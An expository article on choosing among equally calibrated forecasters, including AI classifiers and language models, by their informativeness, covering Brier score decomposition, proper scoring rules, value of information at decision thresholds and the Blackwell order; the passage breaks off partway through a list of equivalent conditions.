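# Choosing among equally calibrated AI advisors by how informative they are

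## What calibration tells a user and what it leaves out

A probability forecast is a number between 0 and 1 that someone assigns to an event before anyone knows whether it will happen. Weather services have published such forecasts for decades, and many AI systems now produce them. For example, an image classifier outputs a probability that a blood cell is cancerous, and a language model can give a percentage chance that its own answer is correct. An *advisor* is any system that gives a user such forecasts. The *outcome* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, and the *base rate* is how often the event happens across all the cases being forecast.

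A user with several advisors to choose from needs some way to compare them, and the usual test is calibration. An advisor is *calibrated* when, among all the cases it puts at 70%, the event happens 70% of the time, and likewise for every other number it uses. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, a survey of the subject, write the condition as

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \mid p(x)=v\,]=v$$

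for every value $v$ that the advisor ever issues, where $x$ is the case, $p(x)$ the forecast and $y$ the outcome. Many advisors can meet this condition and still differ greatly in how much they tell the user, so calibration alone cannot settle the choice.

Calibration lets a user accept an advisor's predictions "at face value", as DeGroot and Fienberg (1983) put it in *On Comparing Probability Forecasters*. Gopalan and Hu give an equivalent description, in which each real outcome is replaced by the toss of a coin weighted to the forecast probability. If the advisor is calibrated, the forecasts paired with these invented outcomes have exactly the same distribution as the forecasts paired with the real ones, so no test that looks only at those pairs can tell the two apart. A user with nothing else to go on can therefore act on a calibrated 70% just as they would on a true probability of 70%.

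Calibration guarantees less than it may seem to. Two calibrated forecasters can give different chances of rain for the same day, such as 60% and 30%, because they group days differently, as Gopalan and Hu note. Neither figure is the single correct chance of rain. Calibration also holds only on average over the whole population, so a disease-risk model can be calibrated overall but badly off for patients with a particular medical history, if those patients are too few to affect the average much. It also depends on which cases the evaluator collects. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that calibration is a property of a confidence measure and a set of questions together. If an evaluator keeps only the questions that the model got wrong, confidence figures that were perfectly calibrated on the full set no longer are.

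For someone choosing an advisor, the most serious gap is that an advisor can be calibrated by repeating the base rate, without distinguishing any case from any other. DeGroot and Fienberg called a forecaster who does this every day well calibrated but "clearly useless as a forecaster" to anyone who knows the base rate. Similarly, if you assign a language model's overall accuracy on a test as its confidence for every question, its calibration error is exactly zero.

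Measured calibration can even favour a useless advisor who gives the same average forecast for every case. Real evaluations have finitely many cases, so chance alone moves the observed frequencies slightly away from an honest advisor's forecasts. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) points out that replacing all the forecasts with their average never raises the measured error under the established measures, and often lowers it. For the most common measures, this is because an overshoot at one forecast level then cancels an undershoot at another.

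### Four calibrated advisors

Suppose that a firm's shipments arrive late half the time, and that four advisors forecast whether each one will be late.

- **Flat** gives 50% for every shipment.
- **Moderate** gives 30% or 70%, equally often.
- **Strong** gives 10% or 90%, equally often.
- **Rare** gives 50% in 84% of cases, 0% in 8% and 100% in 8%.

All four advisors are perfectly calibrated. When Moderate gives 70%, the shipment is late 70% of the time, and when Rare gives 100%, it is always late. Each advisor's forecasts average 50%, the base rate, as any calibrated advisor's must. DeGroot and Fienberg add that any distribution of forecasts with that average could belong to some calibrated forecaster, so calibration rules out very little.

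Such differences could come from the information each advisor uses. If two carriers split the traffic equally, and one is late 30% of the time and the other 70%, an advisor that looks up the carrier is Moderate and one that ignores it is Flat. Flat is then calibrated over all shipments but wrong about each carrier taken separately, which is the subgroup problem again. Rare might be a tracking feed that shows for certain whether a shipment will be late in about one case in six and gives no information about the rest.

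### The Brier score and its three parts

To measure the difference between these advisors, we can start from the *Brier score*, the mean squared difference between forecast and outcome. Lower is better, and 0 is perfect. The score combines how well calibrated the forecasts are with how well they separate cases, and a little algebra splits it into those two parts. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026), a study of what people learn from watching an AI classifier's probabilities, derives the split step by step. A slightly shorter derivation follows.

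Group the cases by forecast. Let $p_k$ be the $k$-th forecast value, $w_k$ the share of cases that receive it, and $q_k$ the frequency of the event among those cases. The base rate is then $\bar y=\sum_k w_k q_k$. For a case in group $k$ with outcome $y$, the forecast misses by $y-p_k$, which is the sum of $y-q_k$ and $q_k-p_k$. Square that sum and average it over the group. The cross term drops out, because the outcomes in the group average exactly $q_k$, and the average cost is

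$$(q_k-p_k)^2+q_k(1-q_k).$$

The first piece is the squared gap between what the advisor forecast and what happened. The second is the variance of the outcomes within the group, which no relabelling of the forecast can remove. Averaged over the groups, that second piece equals $\bar y-\sum_k w_kq_k^2$. Since the mean of a square is the square of the mean plus the variance, $\sum_k w_kq_k^2=\bar y^2+\sum_k w_k(q_k-\bar y)^2$. Putting it together:

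$$\text{Brier}=\text{calibration error}-\text{resolution}+\text{base-rate uncertainty}.$$

Here the calibration error is $\sum_k w_k(q_k-p_k)^2$, the resolution is $\sum_k w_k(\bar y-q_k)^2$, and the base-rate uncertainty is $\bar y(1-\bar y)$.

Murphy (1973) introduced this three-way split in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score*. The term that matters most for choosing among calibrated advisors is *resolution*, the weighted mean squared difference between the event's frequency $q_k$ at each forecast level $p_k$ and the base rate. For a calibrated advisor $q_k=p_k$, so resolution is the variance of its forecasts.

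In the shipment example, the base-rate uncertainty is $0.5\times0.5=0.25$ and every calibration error is zero. Moderate's forecasts are always 0.2 from the base rate, so its resolution is $0.2^2=0.04$. Strong's are always 0.4 away, so its resolution is $0.4^2=0.16$. Rare's are 0.5 away in 16% of cases and equal to the base rate in the rest, so its resolution is $0.16\times0.5^2=0.04$.

| Advisor | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score |
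|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Moderate | 0 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Strong | 0 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| Rare | 0 | 0.04 | 0.21 |

Strong has clearly the highest resolution and Flat the lowest. Moderate and Rare tie exactly, although Moderate is mildly helpful about every shipment while Rare is decisive about a few and uninformative about most. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* constructs a similar pair, both with resolution 1/12. One system gives 0%, 50% or 100%, and the other gives roughly 21% or 79%. Resolution is a summary number, and a user with a particular decision to make may well prefer one of two systems that tie on it.

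The third term depends on the cases, not the advisor, so comparing Brier scores across different tests can mislead. Strong scores 0.09 on shipments that are late half the time. An advisor that always gives 10% for an event with a 10% base rate also scores 0.09, even though it has no resolution.

Calibration error is also easier to repair than low resolution. Suppose Moderate exaggerated its forecasts, giving 10% instead of 30% and 90% instead of 70%. Its resolution would still be 0.04, because it would sort the shipments into the same two groups, but its calibration error would rise to 0.04 and its Brier score to 0.25, the same as Flat's. A user with a record of past forecasts could correct this by reading 10% as 30% and 90% as 70%, but no such relabelling could turn Flat's forecasts into Moderate's. The forecast-verification specialists Zhu and Ebert state the general rule that statistical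 correction can always fix calibration in principle but cannot improve resolution.

Small language models show the same pattern. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, tested five open models from the Qwen2.5 family, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on factual questions and mathematics problems. One signal was the confidence a model stated in words, and another was how far ten sampled answers to the same question agreed. On 842 test questions with both signals, stated confidence had the lower *expected calibration error* (ECE), the average absolute gap between forecast and observed frequency, at 0.037 against 0.070 for agreement. But agreement had twice the resolution, 0.064 against 0.032, and the better Brier score, 0.147 against 0.171, so an evaluator who chose the signal with the lower ECE would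 have chosen the less informative one. Stated confidence mostly stayed near the base rate of 28%, and in nine of the ten combinations of model and task it never went above 50% once recalibrated.

(The reported terms do not quite add up. For stated confidence they give 0.172 instead of 0.171. Ghosh and colleagues sorted the forecasts into ten bins to compute them, and Murphy's split is exact only for forecasts that take a limited set of values, as *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (2020) explains. The discrepancy is far too small to matter here.)

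### Other proper scoring rules

A scoring rule is *proper* if reporting one's true probability gives the best expected score, and *strictly* proper if every other report does worse. The algebra above shows that the Brier score is strictly proper. If the true probability is $q$, a report of $p$ has an expected score of $(p-q)^2+q(1-q)$, which is lowest only at $p=q$. Mean absolute error is not proper. With a true probability of 70%, an honest report has an expected absolute error of $0.7\times0.3+0.3\times0.7=0.42$, while a report of 100% has one of only 0.30. Ranking advisors by mean absolute error would therefore favour exaggeration.

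Murphy's split holds for every proper scoring rule. DeGroot and Fienberg proved it for yes-or-no events. Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, extended it to events with any finite number of outcomes, assuming only that the score is strictly proper. Two ingredients are enough. Let $e(q)$ be the expected score of an honest report when the true probability is $q$, and let $d(p,q)$ be the extra cost of reporting $p$ instead. Then

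$$\text{expected score}= e(\bar y)\;-\;\sum_k w_k\,d(\bar y,q_k)\;+\;\sum_k w_k\,d(p_k,q_k),$$

which reads, from left to right, uncertainty, minus resolution, plus calibration error. For the Brier score $e(q)=q(1-q)$ and $d(p,q)=(p-q)^2$, and the formula reduces to Murphy's. The other common choice is the logarithmic score, minus the logarithm of the probability that the advisor gave to what actually happened. There $e$ is the entropy familiar from information theory, and $d$ is the relative entropy, or Kullback–Leibler divergence.

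All four advisors have zero calibration error under every proper scoring rule, but their resolutions depend on the rule. Under the logarithmic score, the resolutions in bits are 0 for Flat, 0.12 for Moderate, 0.53 for Strong and 0.16 for Rare. Strong still leads and Flat is still last, but Rare and Moderate are no longer tied. Rare is now ahead because the logarithmic score gives more credit for certainty. Foster and Hart (2026) prove the split for sequences of forecasts in *Proper Calibeating* and find that this asymmetry is general. Good calibration under the Brier score carries over to every bounded proper rule, whereas the informativeness part under different rules "need not move in tandem".

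Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* gives a more intuitive way to read the split. It recalibrates the advisor by replacing each forecast with the observed frequency of the event when the advisor gave that forecast. Calibration error is the amount by which recalibration improves the score, and resolution is the amount by which the recalibrated advisor beats a constant forecast of the base rate. Recalibration doesn't change an advisor that is already calibrated, so its resolution is its margin over Flat.

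Siegert uses this reading to warn that the base rate is often too weak a baseline. In one example, forecasts of European summer temperatures were scored with a relative of the Brier score for continuous quantities. Their resolution was 0.079 kelvin when compared with the long-run distribution of temperatures, but 0.043 kelvin when compared with a simple forecast based on the previous summer's temperature. A user could therefore have got nearly half of the apparent information from that simple forecast.

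### Accuracy, sharpness and ranking

Terms for calibration and resolution vary. Meteorologists call calibration "reliability", and many statisticians call resolution "discrimination". Foster and Hart use a "refinement score", which is in effect uncertainty minus resolution, so lower is better. *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition* (Hebling Vieira, 2026) calls the same quantity "sharpness", a word most writers use for something else. Accuracy, sharpness in its usual sense, and AUROC can each be mistaken for resolution. The table below compares them on the four advisors and two miscalibrated ones. Accuracy counts a forecast of exactly 50% as a coin toss.

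| Advisor | Resolution | Variance of forecasts | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 0 | 0 | 50% | 0.50 |
| Moderate | 0.04 | 0.04 | 70% | 0.70 |
| Strong | 0.16 | 0.16 | 90% | 0.90 |
| Rare | 0.04 | 0.04 | 58% | 0.65 |
| Moderate, exaggerated to 10% and 90% | 0.04 | 0.16 | 70% | 0.70 |
| Always certain, always wrong | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0% | 0 |

*Accuracy*, the share of yes-or-no calls that are correct, depends only on which side of 50% each forecast falls. An advisor that moved from 55% to 95% on exactly the right shipments would be no more accurate. Accuracy also depends heavily on the base rate. The verification guide of CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research body, works through a made-up year of daily rain forecasts in which 304 of 365 calls are right, or 83%. A forecaster who never predicted rain would have been right on 260 days, or 71%, with zero resolution. By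 contrast, *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* notes that a judge who is completely confident and always wrong has the highest possible resolution. Such a judge separates the two kinds of case perfectly, and a user who noticed could reverse every answer. The judge's calibration error, however, is 1, the worst possible.

*Sharpness* is the tendency to give forecasts far from the base rate, and the variance of the forecasts is one way to measure it. *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) describes calibration as a joint property of the forecasts and the events, and sharpness as a property of the forecasts alone. Among calibrated advisors, variance equals resolution, which is why Gneiting and colleagues can recommend the sharpest calibrated forecasts. The recommendation fails without calibration. For example, the exaggerated version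 of Moderate is as sharp as Strong but has a quarter of its resolution. A user therefore needs to check an advisor's calibration before treating sharp forecasts as a sign that the advisor is informative.

The *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures ranking ability. In the shipment example, it is the probability that a randomly chosen late shipment received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen punctual one, with ties counting half. Researchers often use it to measure whether a language model's correct answers tend to get higher confidence than its wrong ones. *CALIBER* (2026), a paper on training models to state their confidence, reports AUROC alongside ECE and the Brier score because confidence can be well calibrated on average and still fail to separate right answers from wrong ones.

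AUROC does show that Flat is uninformative, giving it 0.50, the value for pure guessing. But AUROC depends only on the order of the forecasts. An advisor that gave 1% where Moderate gives 30%, and 2% where Moderate gives 70%, would have the same AUROC as Moderate, 0.70, but would badly mislead anyone who believed its numbers. Glahn (2004), reviewing a textbook on forecast verification, called this a major deficiency of the ROC curve. AUROC can also disagree with resolution even when advisors are calibrated. It ranks Moderate above Rare, while the Brier score ranks them equally and the logarithmic score ranks Rare higher.

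## What a calibrated advisor is worth in a particular decision

The scores rank Moderate and Rare differently, but a user with a particular decision to make can choose between them without choosing a score. The user only has to work out how much better they would do with each advisor.

The *value of information* is a user's expected payoff when acting on the advice, minus their expected payoff when acting on the base rate alone. According to Stanford's teaching slides *Value-of-Information*, free information cannot make you worse off, and information that will not change your decision is worth nothing. For calibrated advice, both rules follow from the shape of a single function.

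### Why calibrated advice cannot hurt

Suppose a user must choose one of several actions before knowing whether an event will happen. Action $x$ pays $u(1,x)$ if the event happens and $u(0,x)$ if it does not. If the event has probability $p$, the expected payoff of $x$ is $p\,u(1,x)+(1-p)\,u(0,x)$, which is a straight line when plotted against $p$. The user picks whichever action has the highest line at that point, so the best achievable payoff is

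$$\bar u(p)=\max_x\,\big[\,p\,u(1,x)+(1-p)\,u(0,x)\,\big].$$

As $p$ rises, one action can overtake another only if its line has a greater slope. The slope of the lines' upper edge therefore never decreases, which makes $\bar u$ *convex*, meaning that a straight line between any two points on the curve never passes below the curve.

Now give the user a calibrated advisor. Among the cases with forecast $p$, the event happens with frequency $p$, so a user who takes the forecast at face value earns $\bar u(p)$ on average in those cases and $\mathbb{E}[\bar u(p)]$ overall. Without the advisor, the user would earn $\bar u(\bar y)$, where $\bar y$ is the base rate. A calibrated advisor's forecasts average $\bar y$, and for a convex function the average of the values is at least the value at the average (Jensen's inequality), so

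$$\mathbb{E}[\bar u(p)]\;\ge\;\bar u(\bar y).$$

The value of information is the difference between the expected payoff from choosing the best action after seeing the advisor's forecast and the expected payoff from choosing the best action without it. It is zero when a single action is best at every forecast the advisor issues.

This argument applies when the advice is free, the user responds optimally, and the user knows nothing else about the case. Jessica Hullman stresses the last condition in a 2024 blog post on calibration and decision-making. A doctor who has examined the patient, for example, may do better not to take a model's forecast at face value.

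### Decisions with a threshold

The simplest decision has two actions. Suppose the firm from the shipment example can either send a replacement by courier or do nothing. Sending the replacement costs $t$ and saves 1 if the original shipment is late, but saves nothing if it is on time. The unit is the firm's loss from a late shipment, so if a late shipment costs \$1,000 and the courier costs \$800, then $t=0.8$.

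When the probability of lateness is $p$, sending the courier earns $p-t$ on average and doing nothing earns 0, so the firm should send the courier when $p$ exceeds $t$, its *threshold*. *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues, 2015) equates this threshold with the cost-loss ratio that forecasters have long used to describe their users. *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (Loveday, Taggart and Khanarmuei, 2023) gives the example of a city that cancels its New Year's Eve fireworks if the chance of a thunderstorm exceeds 60%.

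With a calibrated advisor, the user's expected payoff is

$$V(t)=\mathbb{E}[\max(p-t,\,0)].$$

At $t=0.5$, for instance, the firm acts on Moderate's 70% forecasts and ignores the 30% ones. It gains $0.7-0.5=0.2$ on half of its shipments, so $V(0.5)=0.10$. The table gives $V$ for all four advisors at three thresholds.

| Advisor | $V(0.2)$ | $V(0.5)$ | $V(0.8)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
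| Moderate | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Strong | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Rare | 0.316 | 0.04 | 0.016 |

An advisor's value of information is its figure in the table minus Flat's figure in the same column. At thresholds of 0.5 and 0.8 Flat earns nothing, so the value of information equals the advisor's own figure. At 0.2 the courier is cheap enough that a firm with no advice would send one every time and earn 0.30, and Strong adds only 0.05 to that. If a late shipment costs \$1,000 and a courier \$500, the threshold is 0.5, and the firm should pay up to \$100 per shipment for Moderate's forecasts, \$200 for Strong's and \$40 for Rare's.

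Moderate is worthless to the firm with a threshold of 0.8. Its two forecasts, 30% and 70%, are both below 80%, so the firm never sends a courier, just as it would without advice. Moderate does separate the shipments into two groups, one late more than twice as often as the other, but the difference doesn't change the firm's decision. Rare has the same resolution as Moderate and is worth 0.016 here, because in 8% of cases it gives 100% and the firm gains 0.2 by acting. Even Strong is worthless at a threshold of 0.95, because its 90% forecasts are too low to act on, while Rare is still worth $0.08\times0.05=0.004$. An advisor avoids such reversals in ranking only if its $V$ is at least as high as the other advisor's at every threshold.

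Without calibration, advice can do harm. Take the exaggerated version of Moderate, which gives 90% when the true frequency is 70%. At a threshold of 0.8, the firm sends a courier each time it sees a 90% forecast, expecting to gain 0.1, and in fact loses 0.1 on average. Over all shipments it loses 0.05 per shipment, so it would have done better with Flat. Krüger and Ziegel (2019), in *Generic Conditions for Forecast Dominance*, split the payoff of a user who trusts the forecasts into two parts. Leaving out a constant factor of one half, and writing $q(p)$ for the event's true frequency when the forecast is $p$, it is

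$$\int_t^1 P(p>w)\,dw\;+\;\mathbb{E}\big[(q(p)-p)\,\mathbf{1}(p>t)\big],$$

where $\mathbf{1}(p>t)$ is 1 if the user acts and 0 otherwise. The first part is another way of writing $V(t)$. It depends only on how the forecasts are distributed, and it is what the user expects to gain. The second is the correction for miscalibration. In this example they are 0.05 and −0.10.

A slightly miscalibrated advisor can still be a better choice than a calibrated one if it is more informative. *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?* (Feng, Qian and Tang, 2025) describes a rain forecaster that gives 0% or 100% on 99% of days and is always right on those days. On the remaining days it gives 49% when the true frequency is 51%, or 51% when the true frequency is 49%. This forecaster is slightly miscalibrated, but no user would do better with a calibrated one that always gave 50%.

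### Building other decisions from thresholds

Most decisions have more than two options, but as long as the payoff depends only on whether a single event happens, any such decision is a combination of threshold decisions. The reason lies in the shape of $\bar u$. With finitely many actions, it consists of straight segments joined at kinks, where the user switches from one action to the next. Let the kinks be at $t_1,t_2,\dots$, and let $w_i$ be the increase in slope at $t_i$. Then

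$$\bar u(p)=a+bp+\sum_i w_i\max(p-t_i,\,0)$$

for some constants $a$ and $b$. Averaged over a calibrated advisor's forecasts, this becomes $a+b\bar y+\sum_i w_iV(t_i)$. The first two terms are the same for every calibrated advisor, so only the values of $V$ at the kinks matter.

For example, suppose that the firm can also warn its customer in advance, which costs 0.1 and saves half the loss if the shipment is late, while a courier costs 0.5 and saves all of it. A warning earns $0.5p-0.1$ on average and a courier $p-0.5$. The firm should do nothing when the probability of lateness is below 20%, warn the customer between 20% and 80%, and send the courier above that. The slope of $\bar u$ rises by 0.5 at each kink, so an advisor is worth $0.5\,V(0.2)+0.5\,V(0.8)$, and the table gives the answer directly:

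- Flat: 0.15
- Moderate: 0.15
- Strong: 0.20
- Rare: 0.166

Moderate is again no better than Flat, because the firm would warn the customer whether the forecast was 30%, 50% or 70%.

If the user can vary an action continuously, for example by choosing how much spare stock to hold, $\bar u$ may be a smooth curve and the sum becomes an integral. *Likelihood-ratio calibration using prior-weighted proper scoring rules* (2013) describes all these cases as weightings of thresholds. A single two-action decision puts all the weight on one threshold, several such decisions put it on several thresholds, and a continuous range of decisions spreads it over a range of thresholds.

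### Scores as averages over thresholds

Proper scoring rules have the same structure. To see it, compare a user who acts on a forecast with someone who knew the outcome in advance. The user loses $t$ by acting when the event does not happen, and $1-t$ by failing to act when it does. Let $\ell_t(p,y)$ be this loss for a user with threshold $t$, given forecast $p$ and outcome $y$. Apart from some technical conditions, every proper score that gives a perfect forecast 0 is a weighted total of such losses,

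$$S(p,y)=\int_0^1 w(t)\,\ell_t(p,y)\,dt,$$

where the weights $w(t)$ are never negative. The standard reference for this result is Schervish (1989), *A general method for comparing probability assessors*. *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (2009) traces an earlier version to Shuford and colleagues in 1966.

For the Brier score, the weight is 2 at every threshold. If the event happens, users with thresholds above $p$ lose, and their losses add up to $\int_p^1 2(1-t)\,dt=(1-p)^2$. If it does not happen, users with thresholds below $p$ lose, and their losses add up to $\int_0^p 2t\,dt=p^2$. Both totals are the squared error. The same calculation with $w(t)=1/(t(1-t))$ gives the logarithmic score.

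(Published versions differ by a factor of two. Loveday and colleagues double the threshold loss, which halves the weights. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, equate the Brier score with a plain average of the undoubled losses, which is half what it should be. *Weighted Brier Score* (2024) has the factor right.)

Conversely, Foster and Hart show that every decision defines a proper score. The score grades each forecast by the payoff of a user who acted on it, with the sign reversed. Acting on the true probability is best for that user, so reporting the true probability gives the best expected score. They also prove that the calibration error under this score equals what the user loses by taking forecasts at face value instead of relabelling them. For the exaggerated Moderate and a threshold of 0.8, this loss is 0.05,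 because a firm that read 90% as 70% would never send a courier and would earn 0 instead of −0.05.

We can now connect resolution with $V$. Someone who always knew the outcome would earn $\bar y(1-t)$, so with a calibrated advisor the average threshold loss is $\bar y(1-t)-V(t)$. Only $V$ differs between advisors. Applying the Brier weight of 2 to the losses of two calibrated advisors $A$ and $B$ gives

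$$\text{resolution}_A-\text{resolution}_B=2\int_0^1\big[V_A(t)-V_B(t)\big]\,dt,$$

or twice the area between their $V$ curves, counting the area as negative wherever $B$'s curve is higher.

If $B$ is Flat, the bracket is $A$'s value of information, so an advisor's resolution is twice its average value of information across all thresholds. Plotted against the threshold, the value of information for each of the other three advisors is a triangle that peaks at 0.5. Moderate's triangle runs from 0.3 to 0.7 and is 0.10 high. Rare's runs from 0 to 1 but is only 0.04 high. Each has an area of 0.02, so both advisors have a resolution of 0.04. Moderate is worth more to users with thresholds between about 0.36 and 0.64, and Rare is worth more to everyone else. Strong's triangle runs from 0.1 to 0.9 and is 0.20 high, for an area of 0.08 and a resolution of 0.16.

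A Murphy diagram, which Ehm and colleagues introduced, plots the average threshold loss against the threshold, so it shows which users gain or lose from a change of advisor. Loveday and colleagues used one to compare automated day-ahead thunderstorm forecasts for Australia's tropical waters in the summer of 2022–23 with versions that meteorologists had adjusted. The adjusted forecasts were as good or better at most thresholds but worse between 22% and 29%. The researchers attribute the worse results to the meteorologists' habit of capping forecasts just below 30%, which helped users with thresholds of 30% or more but hurt those with thresholds just below that.

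The threshold formula also makes it possible to score an advisor whose probabilities are hidden. *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (Plaud, Saillenfest and colleagues, 2026) does this for language models that return only an answer. The method draws a random threshold $t$ for each yes-or-no question. It then uses a setting that some providers offer to make one answer more likely relative to the other, adjusted so that the model answers "yes" exactly when its hidden probability is at least $t$. That answer is enough to compute the threshold loss, and twice the average loss is an unbiased estimate of the Brier score. The method needs only one query per question, but it adds variance of at most 1/3 divided by the number of questions. With 1,000 questions, the added noise could have a standard deviation of 0.018, nearly half of Moderate's resolution.

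### Which users each score represents

Choosing a score therefore means making an assumption about who will use the advice. Using the Brier score means assuming that users' thresholds are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, so users with thresholds between 1% and 2% count as much as those with thresholds between 50% and 51%.

The logarithmic score gives far more weight to extreme thresholds. The weight is 4 at a threshold of 50% and about 101 at 1%. Flores and colleagues note that this is equivalent to spreading users evenly over the log-odds of their thresholds, $\log(t/(1-t))$. Thresholds between 1% and 10% get about three times as much weight as those between 40% and 60%, whereas under the Brier score they get less than half as much. The logarithmic score therefore suits users for whom one kind of mistake is much worse than the other, such as an official who would evacuate a town at a 2%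 risk of a flood. It ranks Rare above Moderate because Rare has some value at extreme thresholds and Moderate has none there.

The weights of the logarithmic score add up to infinity near 0 and 1, so an advisor's average score becomes infinite if even one event it had called impossible happens. In a solar-flare example from *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, forecasts from the Korean Space Weather Agency had a better Brier score than those from Trinity College Dublin, 0.184 against 0.193, but their logarithmic score was infinite, against 0.587 for Dublin's. The economist Reinhard Selten objected that the rule makes such an error "an unforgivable sin", a value judgment he thought unacceptable. Whether he was right depends on the users, since the penalty is reasonable for someone who would stake everything on a forecast of 0%.

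Levinstein's *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility* (2017) concludes that no single proper score is right for everyone. Someone who thinks there is a 30% chance of rain may later use that figure to decide whether to take an umbrella, drive instead of walking or accept a bet. On his account, the right score for that person is the one whose weights match the decisions they expect to face.

Accuracy puts all its weight on a threshold of 50%, where a false alarm is as bad as a miss. For a calibrated advisor it equals $1-\bar y+2V(0.5)$, which gives the figures reported earlier. It depends on a forecast only through which side of 50% the forecast falls on, and this limitation matters to users with other thresholds. *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) combines forecasts of 30% and 80% for the same event, and gets 55% by averaging them but 63% by multiplying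 their odds. Both results count the same towards accuracy, but a user with a threshold of 60% would act only on the second. Even so, when Flores and colleagues used a language model to classify the metrics in 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences, they found accuracy in more than half of the papers at two of the conferences, and the Brier score in fewer than 15%.

Flores and colleagues cite a result by the statistician David Hand that, for calibrated forecasts, AUROC also reflects an average of threshold losses, but over thresholds drawn from the advisor's own forecasts. Using AUROC therefore means evaluating Moderate by the losses of users with thresholds of 30% and 70%, and Strong by the losses of users with thresholds of 10% and 90%. This choice of thresholds is hard to justify when each user decides case by case, because an advisor's forecasts don't show how harmful different mistakes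 are to its users.

An evaluator who knows roughly what thresholds users have can weight the score towards them. Medical statisticians have criticised the Brier score for averaging over thresholds that no clinician would use. Flores and colleagues respond with a version that covers only a chosen range, such as 5% to 20% for a biopsy decision. *Weighted Brier Score* instead lets the weights vary smoothly across thresholds. If the shipping firm's couriers always cost between 5% and 20% of the loss from a late shipment, a score restricted to that range would rank Moderate and Flat equally, and Rare above both.

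## When one advisor is at least as good for every user

Weighting a score towards the right thresholds requires some knowledge of the users. An evaluator doesn't need this knowledge when one advisor is at least as good as another for every user, whatever the user's threshold or payoffs. In the shipment example, Strong is at least as good as Moderate for every user. However, some users do better with Rare than with Strong, even though Strong's resolution is four times as high.

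The theory comes from statistics. In *Comparison of Experiments* (1951), Blackwell asked when one experiment is more useful than another to anyone who will act on the result. DeGroot and Fienberg applied his answer to forecasters in papers from 1982 and 1983.

### Experiments, garbling and refinement

An *experiment*, in Blackwell's sense, is anything that produces a signal whose distribution depends on the outcome. With a yes-or-no outcome it consists of two distributions, one for the cases where the event happens and one for the cases where it doesn't. An advisor is an experiment whose signals are its forecasts. If a calibrated advisor $A$ gives the forecast $a$ in a share $w_A(a)$ of cases, Bayes' rule says that

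$$P(a\mid 1)=\frac{a\,w_A(a)}{\bar y},\qquad P(a\mid 0)=\frac{(1-a)\,w_A(a)}{1-\bar y}.$$

Strong forecast a 90% chance of lateness for 90% of the late shipments and a 10% chance for the rest. Among the shipments that arrived on time, 10% had a forecast of 90% and the rest had a forecast of 10%.

*Garbling* means passing forecasts through random noise that does not depend on the outcome. Let $h(b\mid a)$ be the chance that the noise turns forecast $a$ into forecast $b$. These chances are nonnegative and add up to 1 for each $a$. Some garblings involve no chance. *Refinement as a Service* (Tang and Zhang, 2026) describes a predictor of clicks on an advertisement that distinguishes three equally common types of user, with click rates of 10%, 50% and 70%. Merging the first two types is a garbling that gives a coarser predictor, which forecasts 30% for both and 70% for the third.

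DeGroot and Fienberg call a calibrated advisor $A$ *at least as refined* as a calibrated advisor $B$ if some garbling $h$ satisfies

$$\sum_a h(b\mid a)\,w_A(a)=w_B(b),\qquad \sum_a h(b\mid a)\,a\,w_A(a)=b\,w_B(b)$$

for every forecast $b$. The first equation makes the garbled forecasts appear as often as $B$'s do. The second makes them calibrated, so that the event happens in a share $b$ of the cases that end up with the label $b$.

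Together the equations imply that someone who sees only $A$'s forecasts can simulate $B$'s. The simulated forecasts have the same statistical properties as $B$'s, but DeGroot (1987) warns in *A Bayesian View of Assessing Uncertainty and Comparing Expert Opinion* that they need not match what $B$ actually forecast on a given day.

### Turning Strong into Moderate

Take each of Strong's forecasts and, with a probability of 25%, swap it for the other one. Then relabel the result, writing 70% where it now reads 90% and 30% where it reads 10%. Of the shipments labelled 70%, three quarters had a forecast of 90% to begin with and one quarter had a forecast of 10%, so the share that is late is

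$$0.75\times0.9+0.25\times0.1=0.70.$$

By the same calculation, 30% of the shipments labelled 30% are late. Each label still covers half of all shipments, so the result matches Moderate exactly.

Börgers (2023), in *Notes on Blackwell Dominance*, writes the relation as a product of matrices. Below, the rows of the first and last matrices stand for late and punctual shipments, and their columns for the high and the low forecast:

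$$\begin{pmatrix}0.9&0.1\\0.1&0.9\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.75&0.25\\0.25&0.75\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.7&0.3\\0.3&0.7\end{pmatrix}.$$

The matrix in the middle is the garbling. Getting from Moderate back to Strong would require multiplying by its inverse, which has entries of 1.5 and −0.5. Those are not probabilities, so randomly altering Moderate's reports cannot reproduce Strong's.

### Five equivalent conditions

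Suppose $A$ and $B$ are calibrated advisors forecasting the same yes-or-no event. The following conditions are equivalent, and if they hold, $A$ *dominates* $B$ in the *Blackwell order*.

- **Users.** Every user, whatever the payoffs, does at least as well with $A$ as with $B$.
- **Garbling.** Some garbling of $A$'s forecasts simulates $B$.
- **Spread.** $A$'s forecasts are a *mean-preserving spread* of $B$'s. That is, one can replace each forecast of $B$'s by a random one that equals it on average, and end up with the distribution of $A$'s forecasts.
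- **Area.** For every $t$ between 0 and 1, $\int_0^t F_A(u)\,du\ge\int_0^t F_B(u)\,du$, where $F_A(u)$ is the share of $A$'s forecasts that are at or below $u$.
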